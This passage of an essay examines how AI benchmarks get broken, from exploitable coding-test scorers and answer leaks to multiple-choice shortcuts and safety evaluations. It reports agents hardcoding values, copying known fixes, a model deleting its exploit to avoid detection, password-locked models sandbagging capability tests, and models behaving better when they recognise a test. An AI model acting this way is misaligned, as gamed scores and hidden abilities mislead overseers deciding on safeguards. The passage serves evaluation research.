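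In the others, the agent and the scorer ran in the same environment with the same privileges, a more basic problem because each patch blocks one route and leaves others open. Wang and colleagues describe such flaws as "not bugs to be patched, but design choices to be undone", which makes them similar to DES's 56-bit key. The loose checks in WebArena and OSWorld were more like ordinary bugs.

Even the zeros show only that one tool, using one type of AI agent, found no further attack within three rounds. The AES candidates, by comparison, had to survive years of attacks by many independent teams. A stronger auditor or a person with a different idea might still find a new attack on either benchmark.

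### Exploitable and exploited

To find out how many benchmark scores are really false, we need evidence about what models and developers actually did.

CAISI's review of its own transcripts is one of the more careful sources because it used several AI reviewers, compared their answers, and had people check the flagged runs. Hamin and Edelman report that 0.3% of runs on Cybench, a set of security puzzles, succeeded because the model found answers or walkthroughs online. On CAISI's version of CVE-Bench, 4.8% succeeded by crashing the server instead of exploiting the specified flaw. Both rates are lower bounds, as are the small rates on SWE-bench Verified mentioned earlier. The difference between the benchmarks suggests that how often models take such shortcuts depends partly on opportunity, although the gap in CVE-Bench's instructions probably contributed.

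Kapoor and colleagues had AI models inspect transcripts from three benchmarks and checked a sample of the flagged runs by hand. On AssistantBench, which asks agents to research questions on the web, they found eight cases where an agent had located the benchmark's own answer. On two science benchmarks, some agents wrote plausible values directly into their code to pass the tests. The review also found that people had mistakenly included real test examples in an agent program distributed with τ-bench. The team had already paid for the runs by then, and threw out those results.

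Other evaluators have found larger effects. According to NIST, the testing company Scale AI caught models searching for benchmark answers online, and their performance fell by about 15% when the company blocked the site that hosted many of the answers. NIST also describes an experiment in which researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic altered tasks to make them impossible without cheating. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more often.

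*CheatBench* (2026) similarly plants opportunities to cheat in ten kinds of task and finds that current agents commonly take them. These experiments measure what models do when cheating is available, and in the impossible tasks it was the only way to pass, so their rates don't show what share of ordinary benchmark scores are false. *CheatBench* also notes that a low score shows only that an agent passed up the planted opportunities.

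Both models and developers can cheat, and developers have more to gain from a high public score than a government evaluator has. Under Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update*, an attempt gets zero if the model finds a solution online during the run, but the team removes the whole submission if the submitter changes the benchmark or gives the agent information about specific tasks. In one case it lists, the company OpenBlock had stored encrypted solutions inside its agent, and later apologised publicly. In another, the company QuantFlow had uploaded the test files with its agent, which it said was an accident.

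These submissions gained unearned scores on a real leaderboard, but they weren't demonstration breaks, because nobody announced them or offered them for checking. They are closer to the secret DES crackers that EFF suspected intelligence agencies of having. Their discovery is stronger evidence of harm than a researcher's exploit, though it reveals less about how far the benchmark could fail.

Some developers have looked for cheating and found little. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), by the AI company Poolside, says the official versions of all four agent benchmarks it used were open to some degree of cheating. Poolside removed one source of leaked answers, checked its results automatically and by hand, and reports no significant cheating. Poolside has an interest in this conclusion, but the finding is consistent with the low rates of cheating CAISI found.

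Transcript reviews probably miss some cases. According to Wang and colleagues, Adam Stein and co-authors found in *Detecting safety violations across many agent traces* (2026) that reviewers can often detect failures only by comparing many runs. An action that looks innocent in one transcript may look suspicious when it recurs in hundreds. Wang and colleagues also cite an Anthropic report of a model that deleted its exploit after use to avoid detection. The true rate of cheating could therefore be well above CAISI's figures, but nobody has a good estimate across benchmarks.

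### A key is right or wrong, a score is partly valid

A benchmark's validity comes in degrees, and a break can ruin some of its scores while leaving others almost unaffected. DES was different because a key either decrypts a message or it doesn't. Once EFF had shown that it could find keys, every message encrypted with single DES was open to the same attack, however careful its sender had been.

At the rate in CAISI's records, 0.3% of all runs, cheating adds only 0.3 percentage points to the average score on SWE-bench Verified. Even several times as much cheating would rarely matter. Wang and colleagues report that another model, IQuest-Coder-V1, claimed 81.4% on SWE-bench but got about a quarter of its correct answers by copying fixes from the projects' version history. Without those answers, its score would be about 61%. BenchJack's 100% is the most a cheat could gain, and doesn't help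 distinguish these two cases.

It also matters what people use the scores for. *Benchmarks as Software* found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. After repairs, the scores of 19 agents rose by up to 12 points, but their order hardly changed. The correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.958, which corresponds to a typical move of one or two places. The faulty version would therefore have helped a buyer choose the best agent, but it would have misled anyone who needed to know what share of tasks an agent could complete. Rankings aren't always so stable, though. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work showing that 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions on SWE-bench Verified were wrong because the tests accepted incorrect patches.

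The Terminal-Bench repairs mainly corrected tasks that were unfair to agents, so this stability doesn't show that the ranking would survive cheating. Gaming is more likely to change the order, because some systems do it and others don't. Suppose an honest agent solves 60% of the tasks and a weaker one scores 90% by cheating. The honest agent's score is as informative as before, but it wrongly ranks second. NIST similarly says that loopholes in effect penalise models that follow the intent of the instructions.

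Unlike DES users, evaluators can often watch the possible attackers, who are the tested model and the people who submit it. When users of SWE-bench Verified discovered that agents could find later fixes in a project's history, they could use the public transcripts to assess how much this had affected the leaderboard. DES users couldn't choose who intercepted their messages, and they had no way to check which old messages somebody had read.

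An honest laboratory that runs a broken benchmark itself and reviews the transcripts may still learn something from it, provided the model doesn't behave differently because it recognises the test. A public leaderboard that accepts scores from strangers without supporting evidence has much less protection against gamed scores. The same break could therefore justify retiring the benchmark from the leaderboard while the laboratory keeps using it.

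## Whether users move to a better benchmark once one is discredited

Some users of AI benchmarks switch within weeks of learning that one is unreliable, but the replacement may have similar faults. SWE-bench is the best-documented case, because OpenAI publicly withdrew its support from two versions of it in 2026, mainly over unfair tests and memorised answers. Others showed that models could also game the second version, and at least one influential user dropped it for that reason.

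### OpenAI drops SWE-bench Verified

When OpenAI assembled SWE-bench Verified in 2024, three developers rated each candidate task, and a serious complaint from any one of them excluded it. This removed 68.3% of the tasks they reviewed. OpenAI thought the filter was probably too strict. It also warned that models trained on internet text had likely seen some of the tasks.

By early 2026 the best score was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier, and OpenAI investigated whether faulty tasks were causing the remaining failures. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each of the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts, and another team rechecked every problem they reported. On 23 February 2026 OpenAI announced that at least 59.4% of the 138 tasks had serious faults and that it would stop reporting scores on the benchmark.

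In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required some detail of the original fix that the task description didn't mention. One task is to write a tool that reads Python's type hints, but its tests import a function called get_annotation, so a working solution fails if it uses any other name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features outside the description. A SymPy task describes one fault, but its tests cover three because the original programmer had fixed all three at once.

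The 59.4% comes to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the full 500, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) correctly reports. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* wrongly gave 59.4% as the share of the whole benchmark. If no model could pass those 82 tasks fairly, the highest fair score would be 83.6%, less than three points above the record at the time. The real maximum could be lower, since OpenAI didn't audit the other 362 tasks. But o3 kept solving those tasks, so fewer of them should have tests that reject correct answers.

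OpenAI also tested for contamination by using GPT-5 to probe three models on every task: GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 had the answer and 15 turns to draw it out. A judge model rated how much the tested model revealed, and a second judge checked the worst cases to make sure GPT-5 hadn't given too much away. All three models could reproduce some fixes or task descriptions from memory, and in one case Gemini did so from the task's ID alone. OpenAI published examples but no count of the affected tasks, so it's hard to tell how much contamination had raised any model's score.

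The two problems made each other worse, because a model that remembers the original fix can pass an unfair test that other models would fail. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, the tests require a parameter called edit_only, which the description doesn't mention, but the model recalled it in its written reasoning from the project's later release notes. Those 31 tasks account for 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the best score had gained in the previous six months. Some of the solutions may have been lucky guesses, but together they make it doubtful that the recent gains reflected better programming.

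### The replacement lasted less than five months

OpenAI recommended that other developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from the data company Scale AI with 731 public tasks. OpenAI's contamination check had found fewer and milder cases in Pro, and no model could recite a complete fix. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, also adopted Pro for its public dashboard of AI progress, as its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains.

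The next day, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, urged readers not to switch. It described an audit of 100 random Pro tasks, done with help from Anthropic's Claude. The most common fault was lenient tests, which in many cases barely checked the feature the task asked for. In one task the tests required a wrong answer, because the original programmers had made a mistake and fixed it only later. A commenter who had audited the whole set estimated that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable, and said the maintainers had not replied to a report about the problem.

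OpenAI audited Pro after the best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter read each task's instructions, its tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. OpenAI then reviewed the flagged tasks in two ways. In the first, AI agents ran the tests and explored the code for each task several times before a researcher made the final decision. This review classed 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the second, five engineers judged each task, forming their own view before they saw the AI's analysis. They classed 249 as broken, or 34.1%.

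OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* puts the result at about 30% and retracts the recommendation to use Pro. Neither review could catch a broken task that the automated filter had missed. Sina's *双标?! 刚被 Grok4.5 反超，OpenAI 立刻推翻自己曾经主推的 AI 编码基准* (2026) dates the announcement to 9 July 2026, which may still have been 8 July in California. The recommendation had lasted about four and a half months.

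Pro repeated many of Verified's faults because Scale AI built it in much the same way. Both grade models with tests that programmers wrote for a past change to a real project. Those programmers only needed to check their own work, often after a long discussion that the model never sees. Scale AI tried to compensate by adding a list of requirements to each task. But some lists left out things a model needed to pass the tests, and others, according to the LessWrong post, included many details that no test checked.

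OpenAI named no replacement the second time, but asked for new benchmarks written by experienced developers specifically to test models. Someone who gave up single DES in 1999 could use Triple DES until AES was ready, but in July 2026 a developer who took OpenAI's advice had to choose among several young benchmarks that had received much less scrutiny than Pro.

### Unfair tests and gameable tests

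OpenAI's audits mostly concerned tests that fail good work. This fault is different from gameability and usually lowers scores. Of the four types of fault in the Pro audit, only low-coverage tests let a model pass without doing the whole job. The engineers chose low coverage as the most common problem for 9.4% of Pro's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the AI-assisted review. Neither withdrawal is therefore good evidence that a public exploit makes people abandon a benchmark.

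Later accounts of why SWE-bench Verified stopped being useful sometimes differ from OpenAI's. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) write in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that it stopped being useful at the frontier after leading systems saturated it and contamination became hard to rule out. They omit the unfair tests, which OpenAI had listed first, and they report saturation, whereas OpenAI had described slowing progress.

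Pro did have a gaming problem as well, and other people were exposing it in the weeks before OpenAI's retraction.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2025 | Users report that the software images for SWE-bench, and later for Pro, contain the fixes the agent is supposed to write |
| May 2026 | BenchJack passes all 731 Pro tasks without solving any |
| Late May 2026 | The company Datacurve publishes a rival benchmark, DeepSWE, and reports that Claude models read the answers in Pro |
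| Mid-June 2026 | Artificial Analysis drops Pro from its coding index |
| 25 June 2026 | Cursor, which makes a coding tool, measures how often models look up the answers |
| 8 or 9 July 2026 | OpenAI retracts its recommendation |
| October 2026 | Scale AI publishes a repaired version |

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests and ranks AI models, reacted fastest. The version history in its *Coding Agent Index Methodology* shows that the firm launched the index in May 2026 with a version of Pro as one of three components, and removed it in June. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the firm removed it because some models had copied the solution from a project's history. Users had publicly reported that leak the year before, but Artificial Analysis chose Pro anyway, and apparently dropped it only after seeing evidence that leading models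 were using the leak. The earlier reports and the later evidence differ much as Wiener's paper design and EFF's machine did, although this is only one decision by one firm.

OpenAI's retraction came two weeks after Cursor's study, but it doesn't mention looked-up answers. An audit that needed five engineers for each of 286 tasks had probably begun well before the study appeared.

### How much the leak mattered

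*Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, by Jain, describes a study by Cursor, which DoNews' *Cursor研究发现编程AI在基准测试中频繁“作弊”* dates to 25 June. An AI reviewer read the full record of 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting and concluded that the model had retrieved the known fix instead of working it out in 63% of the successful ones. Cursor then hid the project histories, restricted internet access and ran the benchmark again. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0% and that of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%, while the older Opus 4.6 lost less than a point.

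Fixes that Opus looked up accounted for about 55 points of its original score, but closing the leaks lowered that score by only 14. The model could evidently have solved roughly three quarters of those tasks without looking up the answers. Dan and colleagues found a similar pattern in a leading model that copied fixes on 351 tasks. With the source blocked, it still passed 237 of them, or about two thirds. The 63% figure therefore greatly overstates how much of the score was undeserved. But a 14-point error is still far larger than the usual gap between leading models, and the error was larger for some models than for others, which makes rankings unreliable too.

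### Did OpenAI retire a test on which rivals led?

In its headline, Sina accuses OpenAI of a double standard for disowning Pro just after xAI's Grok 4.5 overtook OpenAI, and quotes a reader asking whether OpenAI changes the exam paper when it can't bear to lose. The Decoder had raised a milder version of this suspicion in February, noting that a contaminated benchmark can make rivals, especially open-source models, look better than they are.

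OpenAI stood to gain from Pro's replacement. When Artificial Analysis replaced Pro with DeepSWE, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, rose from 65 to 76 points and passed Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73. Codex had scored only 31 on Pro, compared with 64 to 84 on other tests. OpenAI may have picked a convenient moment, but the timing is the only evidence that self-interest influenced it, and the faults in Pro were real. People with different interests reached similar conclusions. Scale AI had reason to defend its own benchmark but changed or discarded two thirds of the tasks, and Cursor published a result in which its own model had the largest drop.

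Most of Pro's critics had a product to promote. Datacurve attacked it while launching DeepSWE, which VentureBeat covered as a shake-up of the rankings in *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*. Cursor wrote that it prefers tests like its own CursorBench. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, argued in *Introducing FrontierCode* that Verified and Pro often misclassify solutions. These companies' commercial interest doesn't make the faults less real, just as RSA's didn't when it offered prizes for breaking DES, but it is a reason to be careful about the replacements they offer.

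### What the maintainers repaired

Scale AI released the repaired benchmark, SWE-bench Pro V2, in October 2026, about three months after the retraction and roughly a year after users first reported the leak. Its 23 contracted engineers spent 404 hours on the tasks. They repaired 391, discarded 89, and left the other 251 unchanged apart from a stricter scorer. If an instruction omitted something the tests required, the engineers added it. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the fix, then tried to solve the new version from its text alone, and Scale AI kept the edit only if that solution passed.

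The new version also limits gaming by blocking agents' network access to everything except the model. It grades each patch in a fresh copy of the project, so the agent's other changes don't count. Dan and colleagues acknowledge that V2 can't prevent a model from reproducing fixes it saw in training.

The repair left the benchmark with little ability to distinguish the best models. Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of V2's tasks, and even a set of 51 hard tasks doesn't separate the top four systems. Dan and colleagues argue that V2 is still useful for comparing cheaper models, which scored as low as 87.2%, and for catching faults in coding products. That seems right, but a company launching a leading model has little reason to return to V2.

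Meanwhile, others had made their own repairs. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) describes SWE-Bench Pro Verified, whose makers collected 119 publicly reported problem tasks and revised 102, 75 of them because the tests were too narrow. *One to More, More to One* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, uses the original benchmark with 113 tasks removed, leaving 618. A "Pro" score from late 2026 could therefore refer to at least four different sets of tasks.

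Terminal-Bench has been repaired more steadily. According to *Benchmarks as Software*, version 2.0 went through human review and exploit testing before release, yet users filed over 50 reports of faulty tasks within months. Version 2.1 fixed 28 tasks, including 11 that the Chinese AI company Z.ai had already identified in its own corrected version. Artificial Analysis adopted version 2.1 in August 2026, then moved to a harder version 4.0 in September and to 4.1 in November.

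Pro V2 and Terminal-Bench 4.1 both closed kinds of security holes that BenchJack had exploited in May. Version 4.1 runs the agent's code as an untrusted user in a separate process during grading, so version 4.0 had been released with some of the old weakness. These fixes took five or six months, and it isn't clear that BenchJack prompted them. Dan and colleagues don't cite it, and the Terminal-Bench team was already making repairs for other reasons.

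A repair also has to reach the people who run the test. Jain notes that the SWE-bench maintainers had removed later fixes from their software images, but Cursor was still using copies from before the change. Nobody can withdraw old copies of a benchmark, and people who report scores rarely say which copy they used.

### τ-bench and the Chatbot Arena

The company Sierra published τ²-bench, the successor to the customer service test τ-bench, in June 2025. A month later, Zhu and colleagues published their finding that an agent that does nothing could partly pass τ-bench. By the end of that year, Anthropic and Google were quoting τ²-bench in their model launches. Users moved quickly, but the exploit can't have started the move, because Sierra had already designed τ²-bench to test a new kind of task, in which the customer can also act.

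The Chatbot Arena had no such successor, and it kept its users through a much more public scandal. Arena users compare replies from two anonymous models, and their votes for the better reply produce a ranking. In April 2025 Meta advertised that its new model, Llama 4 Maverick, ranked second. The version on the Arena was an experimental one, tuned for conversation, that Meta had not released. LMArena, which runs the site, said Meta should have made this clearer. LMArena also tightened its rules and tested the released version, which placed 32nd.

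Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some large companies could test many private variants on the Arena and publish only the best result. They found that Meta tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4. Luck affects each score, so the highest of many is likely to be too high even if the variants are equally good. LMArena disputed much of the paper and continued to allow private testing.

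The Arena ranking kept its marketing value after the criticism. When Google launched Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it advertised the model's first place, with a score of 1501. Users may have stayed partly because few other organisations could collect so many human votes. The criticism was also more about unequal treatment of companies than about the votes themselves, so users could reasonably think the ranking was biased but still informative.

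### What model launches report

Developers gave up SWE-bench gradually. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it reported a score on SWE-bench Pro and acknowledged in a footnote that labs had noted evidence of memorisation. Anthropic included a similar footnote about Verified, Pro and a multilingual version when it released Claude Opus 4.7. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, complains that the labs now know enough to footnote their own headline numbers but keep reporting them.

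Cognition's launches allow a before-and-after comparison. *SWE-1.7* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, 8 July 2026) reported the new model's results on SWE-Bench Multilingual, Terminal-Bench and Cognition's own FrontierCode. Two months later, the results table in Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) listed FrontierCode, DeepSWE and two versions of Terminal-Bench, but no version of SWE-bench.

By November, Anthropic was emphasizing finished work. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) opens with software migrations, working electronic devices and a computer-checked version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that took 30 hours. But benchmarks still made the news. Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) put the models' record scores in the headline.

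Outside testers have also run recent models on the newer benchmarks. Dan and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra solved 96.9% of the tasks in Pro V2. On Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), which tests whether a project's maintainers would accept the code, the same model scored 42.8% and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 26.3%. The two models were only about six points apart on the previous version.

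### Why people keep quoting old benchmarks

A new benchmark starts with no past scores, so if a developer switches to it, customers can't easily see whether this year's model is better than last year's. Running the old models on the new benchmark costs money, and their makers may have withdrawn some of them. Some repairs to an existing benchmark reduce this problem. Because Terminal-Bench 4.1 kept the tasks of version 4.0 and changed only the grading, Artificial Analysis could apply the new scorer to agents' saved work without running them again. Triple DES had a similar advantage because it worked with older equipment.

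High scores also help sell models. Ganhotra points out that SWE-bench Verified scores had become standard in launch posts and sales presentations by the time OpenAI disowned the benchmark, and cites a survey of 100 corporate technology chiefs in which outside benchmark scores were a routine part of choosing a model. A developer that drops a popular benchmark on its own may look as if it's hiding a bad result, and it may also do worse on the new one. Cognition's SWE-2 came first of seven models on Terminal-Bench 2.1, with 92.8%, but scored 27.3% on version 4, less than half of GPT-6 Astra's 57.9%. Cognition published both results, but a less candid company could have published only the first.

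Some developers have moved to benchmarks that nobody outside can check. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it reported a score of 73.1% on an internal coding test, compared with 68.5% for its predecessor, but disclosed nothing about the test's tasks or how it had vetted them. A secret test is harder to memorise, but outsiders can't audit it, and outside audits revealed that many of Pro's tests were too lenient. FrontierCode 2.0 also keeps its tasks private, but Artificial Analysis can run them independently, and an attempt scores zero if the agent looked up the original solution.

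No organization in AI has the standing NIST had with DES. NIST couldn't force private companies to change ciphers, but it wrote the standard and sold no rival product. OpenAI could only stop reporting a score and advise its competitors to do the same. Artificial Analysis controls its own index and replaced the code-writing test in it twice between June and October 2026. Its decisions matter to developers who care about their place in the index, much as browser makers' decisions mattered to website owners, but developers can still choose which scores to publish in a launch post.

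Without such an authority, people who want to act on an audit need to be able to check it. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI published its findings on both benchmarks without saying which tasks it had judged broken. The researchers who cut Pro to 618 tasks removed only tasks that somebody had released specific evidence against. They attributed 112 of the 113 removals to an outsider's public audit and one to OpenAI, although OpenAI had judged at least 200 tasks broken.

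## Safety evaluations, where the model itself may game the test

A safety evaluation can support a decision to release a model, so a wrong result may do far more harm than an inflated leaderboard score. A company that picks the wrong coding assistant wastes some money and can switch next year. If a developer releases a model that helps people build biological weapons because it passed a test it should have failed, the damage may be irreversible. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers widely use tests for dangerous capabilities to decide when a model needs extra safeguards. A false pass can therefore leave a dangerous model without those safeguards.

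A false alarm also does harm, because the developer delays or restricts a safe model. Whether a flaw produces a false pass or a false alarm depends on the test. The exploitable scorers in coding benchmarks inflate scores. An inflated score is a false pass on a test of honesty but a false alarm on a test of dangerous knowledge.

### Guessing without the question

TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions designed to tempt models into repeating common misconceptions. Researchers often use a multiple-choice version with one correct answer. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) recounts how Turner and Kurzeja found in 2025 that they could do well on this version with ordinary test-taking tricks. Many of the wrong options were paraphrases of one another, and since only one option could be correct, it was usually the one that differed from the rest. A simple procedure that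 compared the options, without access to the question, got about two thirds of the answers right. Random guessing would get about 22%, and GPT-4 scored 60% at its release.

After seeing a draft of the criticism, TruthfulQA's makers quickly released a new version that pairs each correct answer with a single wrong one. They found that models scored similarly on both versions, which suggests that most models hadn't been using the trick and that the old results were roughly right. They still recommended the new version in case future models used the trick. This is about as good a reaction to a demonstration as one could hope for, but the new version turned out to have shortcuts of its own.

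Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small language model on half of the new pairs, without the questions, and tested it on the other half. It chose correctly 83% of the time, where chance is 50%. Namjoo's team later used a much cruder formula with six inputs, including answer length, the number of negative words and the amount of hedging. It scored 68.9%, or 62.5% without the count of negative words. The count helps partly because the true answer to a question about a popular myth is often some form of "no".

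Neither result shows that the models on a leaderboard are cheating. Chandak's classifier was trained on hundreds of answers from the same test, and Chandak and colleagues note that a model which can see the question won't necessarily use the shortcut. Success without the question also isn't always a flaw in the test, because *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) reports that a model sometimes works out the question from the options and then answers it, which takes real knowledge. *BenchMarker* (2026) describes a way to tell this apart from a shortcut. Three models answer from the options alone and guess the missing question, and the method counts a shortcut only if they get the answer right but the question wrong.

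Namjoo's team repaired the test again by removing the pairs that most helped their formula. The six features were almost useless on the 476 of 790 pairs that remained. But the team had checked mainly for those features, and another benchmark shows why that might not be enough. Researchers made GoldenSwag, a cleaned-up subset of the common-sense test HellaSwag, because models could answer much of HellaSwag without the question. Chandak's team trained a classifier on each, and it scored 87% on HellaSwag and 93% on GoldenSwag.

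Chandak's team would rather drop the multiple-choice options. The tested model writes its own answer, and a second model checks whether it matches a reference answer. On a set of difficult maths problems, this method agreed almost perfectly with a reliable automatic check (0.97 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Multiple choice scored 0.26, mostly because models got credit for choosing answers they couldn't produce themselves. TruthfulQA began as a free-form test, so this would return it to its original design with a better scorer.

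New tests can also reuse old questions. HaluEval QA tests whether a model can spot made-up answers, but the made-up answers average 11.2 words and the accurate ones 2.3, so length alone is almost enough to tell them apart. Namjoo and colleagues found that a later benchmark, HaluBench, had copied 10,000 of its 14,900 examples from HaluEval QA. Someone who stopped using HaluEval QA because of this flaw could easily have switched to HaluBench.

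### Shortcuts in a test of hazardous knowledge

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark uses multiple-choice questions to test for knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. The questions are meant to be harmless, but a model that answers them well is more likely to know hazardous things too. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of removing dangerous material from training data, reports that always picking the longest answer in the biology part gets 46% right, compared with 25% for random guessing. When three language models saw only the answer options, all three got the same 405 of the 1,273 questions right, or 32%. If they had guessed independently and at random, all three would have been right on about 20.

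These shortcuts make a model look more knowledgeable than it is, so the usual result is a false alarm. If anything, they make a low WMDP score slightly more reassuring, but only if the model was trying and failed even with the extra help.

The shortcuts are a bigger problem when researchers use WMDP to compare safeguards. *Deep Ignorance* compared filtering the training data with circuit breaking, which disrupts a trained model's processing of dangerous topics. Circuit breaking did slightly better on multiple-choice questions with the guessable ones removed, but filtering did slightly better when the researchers scored each answer separately, so that the model couldn't compare the options. A developer could therefore have preferred either method, depending on the test format.

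A similar problem arises when researchers try to recover knowledge that a safeguard was supposed to remove. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) looked at 28 cyber questions. The correct answer was the longest option in 11 of the 21 questions (52%) where a recovery attempt raised the model's accuracy, and in one of the other seven (14%). Some of the accuracy gain may therefore have come from better guessing rather than recovered knowledge, though the sample is tiny.

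*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) also warns that using WMDP alone "may yield a false sense of model safety", because knowing facts is different from helping someone carry out an attack, and because threats change while the questions stay the same. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) may be a better test for biology. The research group Epoch AI considers it much more informative because it targets the practical know-how a person would need in a laboratory, whereas WMDP's questions resemble a textbook's.

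A demonstration break of a question set is easy to define. Somebody publishes a program that scores well without seeing the questions, and anyone can run it. The TruthfulQA results fit this description fairly well. A break is much harder to define when the model itself is suspected of gaming the test.

### Hiding an ability from the testers

Tests for dangerous capabilities assume that the model does its best. A sandbagging model would make them worthless, since a low score could mean either that it can't do the task or that it chose not to. Taylor's team, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the nonprofit FAR.AI and Anthropic, tested whether testers could tell the difference.

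They organised a game between two teams of three or four people. The red team prepared five models. Two were sandbaggers, trained to underperform on at least one test unless a secret password appeared in the input. The other three were honest, but the red team could give them odd habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives, to make them look suspicious. The blue team received the models and their test results and had to say which were sandbagging. It could also compare them with a weaker model it knew to be honest.

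The password let the red team prove that a model still had the ability. To qualify as a sandbagger, a model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher with the password than without it on one of the tests. The password couldn't contain any hint about the task. Honest models were allowed to score at most five points below the model they came from.

| Round | Blue team's time | Methods | Result |
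|---|---|---|---|
| Trial, with simple models | 40 person-hours | Reading transcripts, varying the instructions | Missed one of two sandbaggers |
| Final, first phase | 160 person-hours | The same, plus monitoring the models' internal activity | 1 of 5 models classified correctly |
| Final, second phase | 80 person-hours | Additional training of the models | 2 of 5 models classified correctly |

In the first phase of the final game, the blue team classified only one of the five models correctly. It missed one sandbagger and accused all three honest models, while coin tosses would have got 2.5 right on average. Reading transcripts failed because the red team had trained the sandbaggers to imitate a genuinely weaker model, so their mistakes looked natural. Monitoring internal activity worked better and correctly signalled deception in one sandbagger, but the honest models' odd habits also set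 it off, and the blue team didn't know which signals to trust.

Additional training was the most useful method. When the blue team trained a sandbagger on a single correct example from the test, it returned to full performance, as did every other sandbagger in the study. But the same training sometimes improved the honest models too, so a higher score afterwards didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging is easier than detecting it, and recommend that developers do this kind of training before measuring a model's abilities.

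That advice makes sense for a developer, who mostly wants to know what the model can do and can consider intent later. Outside testers often can't follow it, because they can send the model requests but can't train it. The training also has to use examples from the test in question. When Taylor's team used examples from tests on which the model wasn't sandbagging, the training didn't bring out the hidden ability.

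### Why the bad models have to be built

To demonstrate a break in a capability test, someone would show that a model known to be dangerous still passes as harmless. For a behaviour test, they would show that a model known to misbehave elsewhere still behaves well in the test.

When an ordinary model gets a low score on a virology test, it is hard to know whether it gamed the test, because there is no second, reliable record of what it can do. If there were, the test would hardly be necessary. Researchers therefore have to create a model with a bad property that they planted and can reveal at will. The password in Taylor's study lets others check the claim, as the published message did in the DES contests.

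Taylor's study comes close to a demonstration break. The team published the models and selected transcripts, so others can check the result, and reported how many hours the blue team spent. But the game only showed that a set of detection methods failed on general capability tests, with one mid-sized open model as the base. Nobody got a dangerous model past a particular developer's release tests. The study also had only ten models and one blue team, too few to estimate how often testers would fail.

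A model built to sandbag proves that the test can pass a bad model, but it doesn't show that any ordinary model sandbags, or how likely one is to start. The DES result applied directly to real traffic, because the message that EFF's machine decrypted was just like the messages that banks were sending. A model trained directly to underperform may differ a lot from one that learned to do so by accident. The deliberately trained model doesn't need to reason about its strategy in writing, which removes one way of catching it. An accidental sandbagger that did reason in writing might be easier to catch, or it might be harder if it noticed the testers' efforts and adapted to them.

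The same doubt applies to successful results. Training on one example restored the password-locked models' performance, but Taylor's team warns that these models may be unusually easy to restore. A model that came to underperform without being built to do so might be harder to restore. Testers who catch every purpose-built model still don't know whether their methods would work on models of that other kind.

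The red team's models are realistic, however, for one threat: a dishonest developer, who could build the same kind of model to avoid regulation. An evaluation that a government uses to police unwilling companies should probably have to survive this kind of attack before anyone relies on it.

### Behaving well for the examiner

Behaviour tests put a model in a situation where it could lie, cheat or exceed its authority, and record what it does. A model that recognises the situation as a test may behave better than it would otherwise. Taylor's team cites earlier evidence that leading models can recognise evaluations and act differently during them.

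It has become a routine objection to developers' safety claims that the model may have known it was being tested. In March, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. One of its concerns was that evaluation awareness might have weakened the tests of the model's alignment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its own limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common, and models' hidden abilities stronger, than the company believes.

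Developers need to measure how much a model's behaviour changes when it thinks it's being tested. This is difficult because the model's behaviour when it doesn't think so is hard to observe in a test. The obvious method is to count the transcripts in which a model writes that it might be in a test, but that count misses any model that notices and doesn't mention it. It also includes models that notice but would have behaved the same way anyway, so their awareness doesn't affect the result.

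A demonstration break would get around this problem the same way the password does. Somebody would train a model to misbehave except when it saw signs of a test, confirm the misbehaviour, then run the developer's standard tests and get a clean result. That would discredit a clean result as evidence that a model doesn't behave this way, without showing that the developer's own model does.

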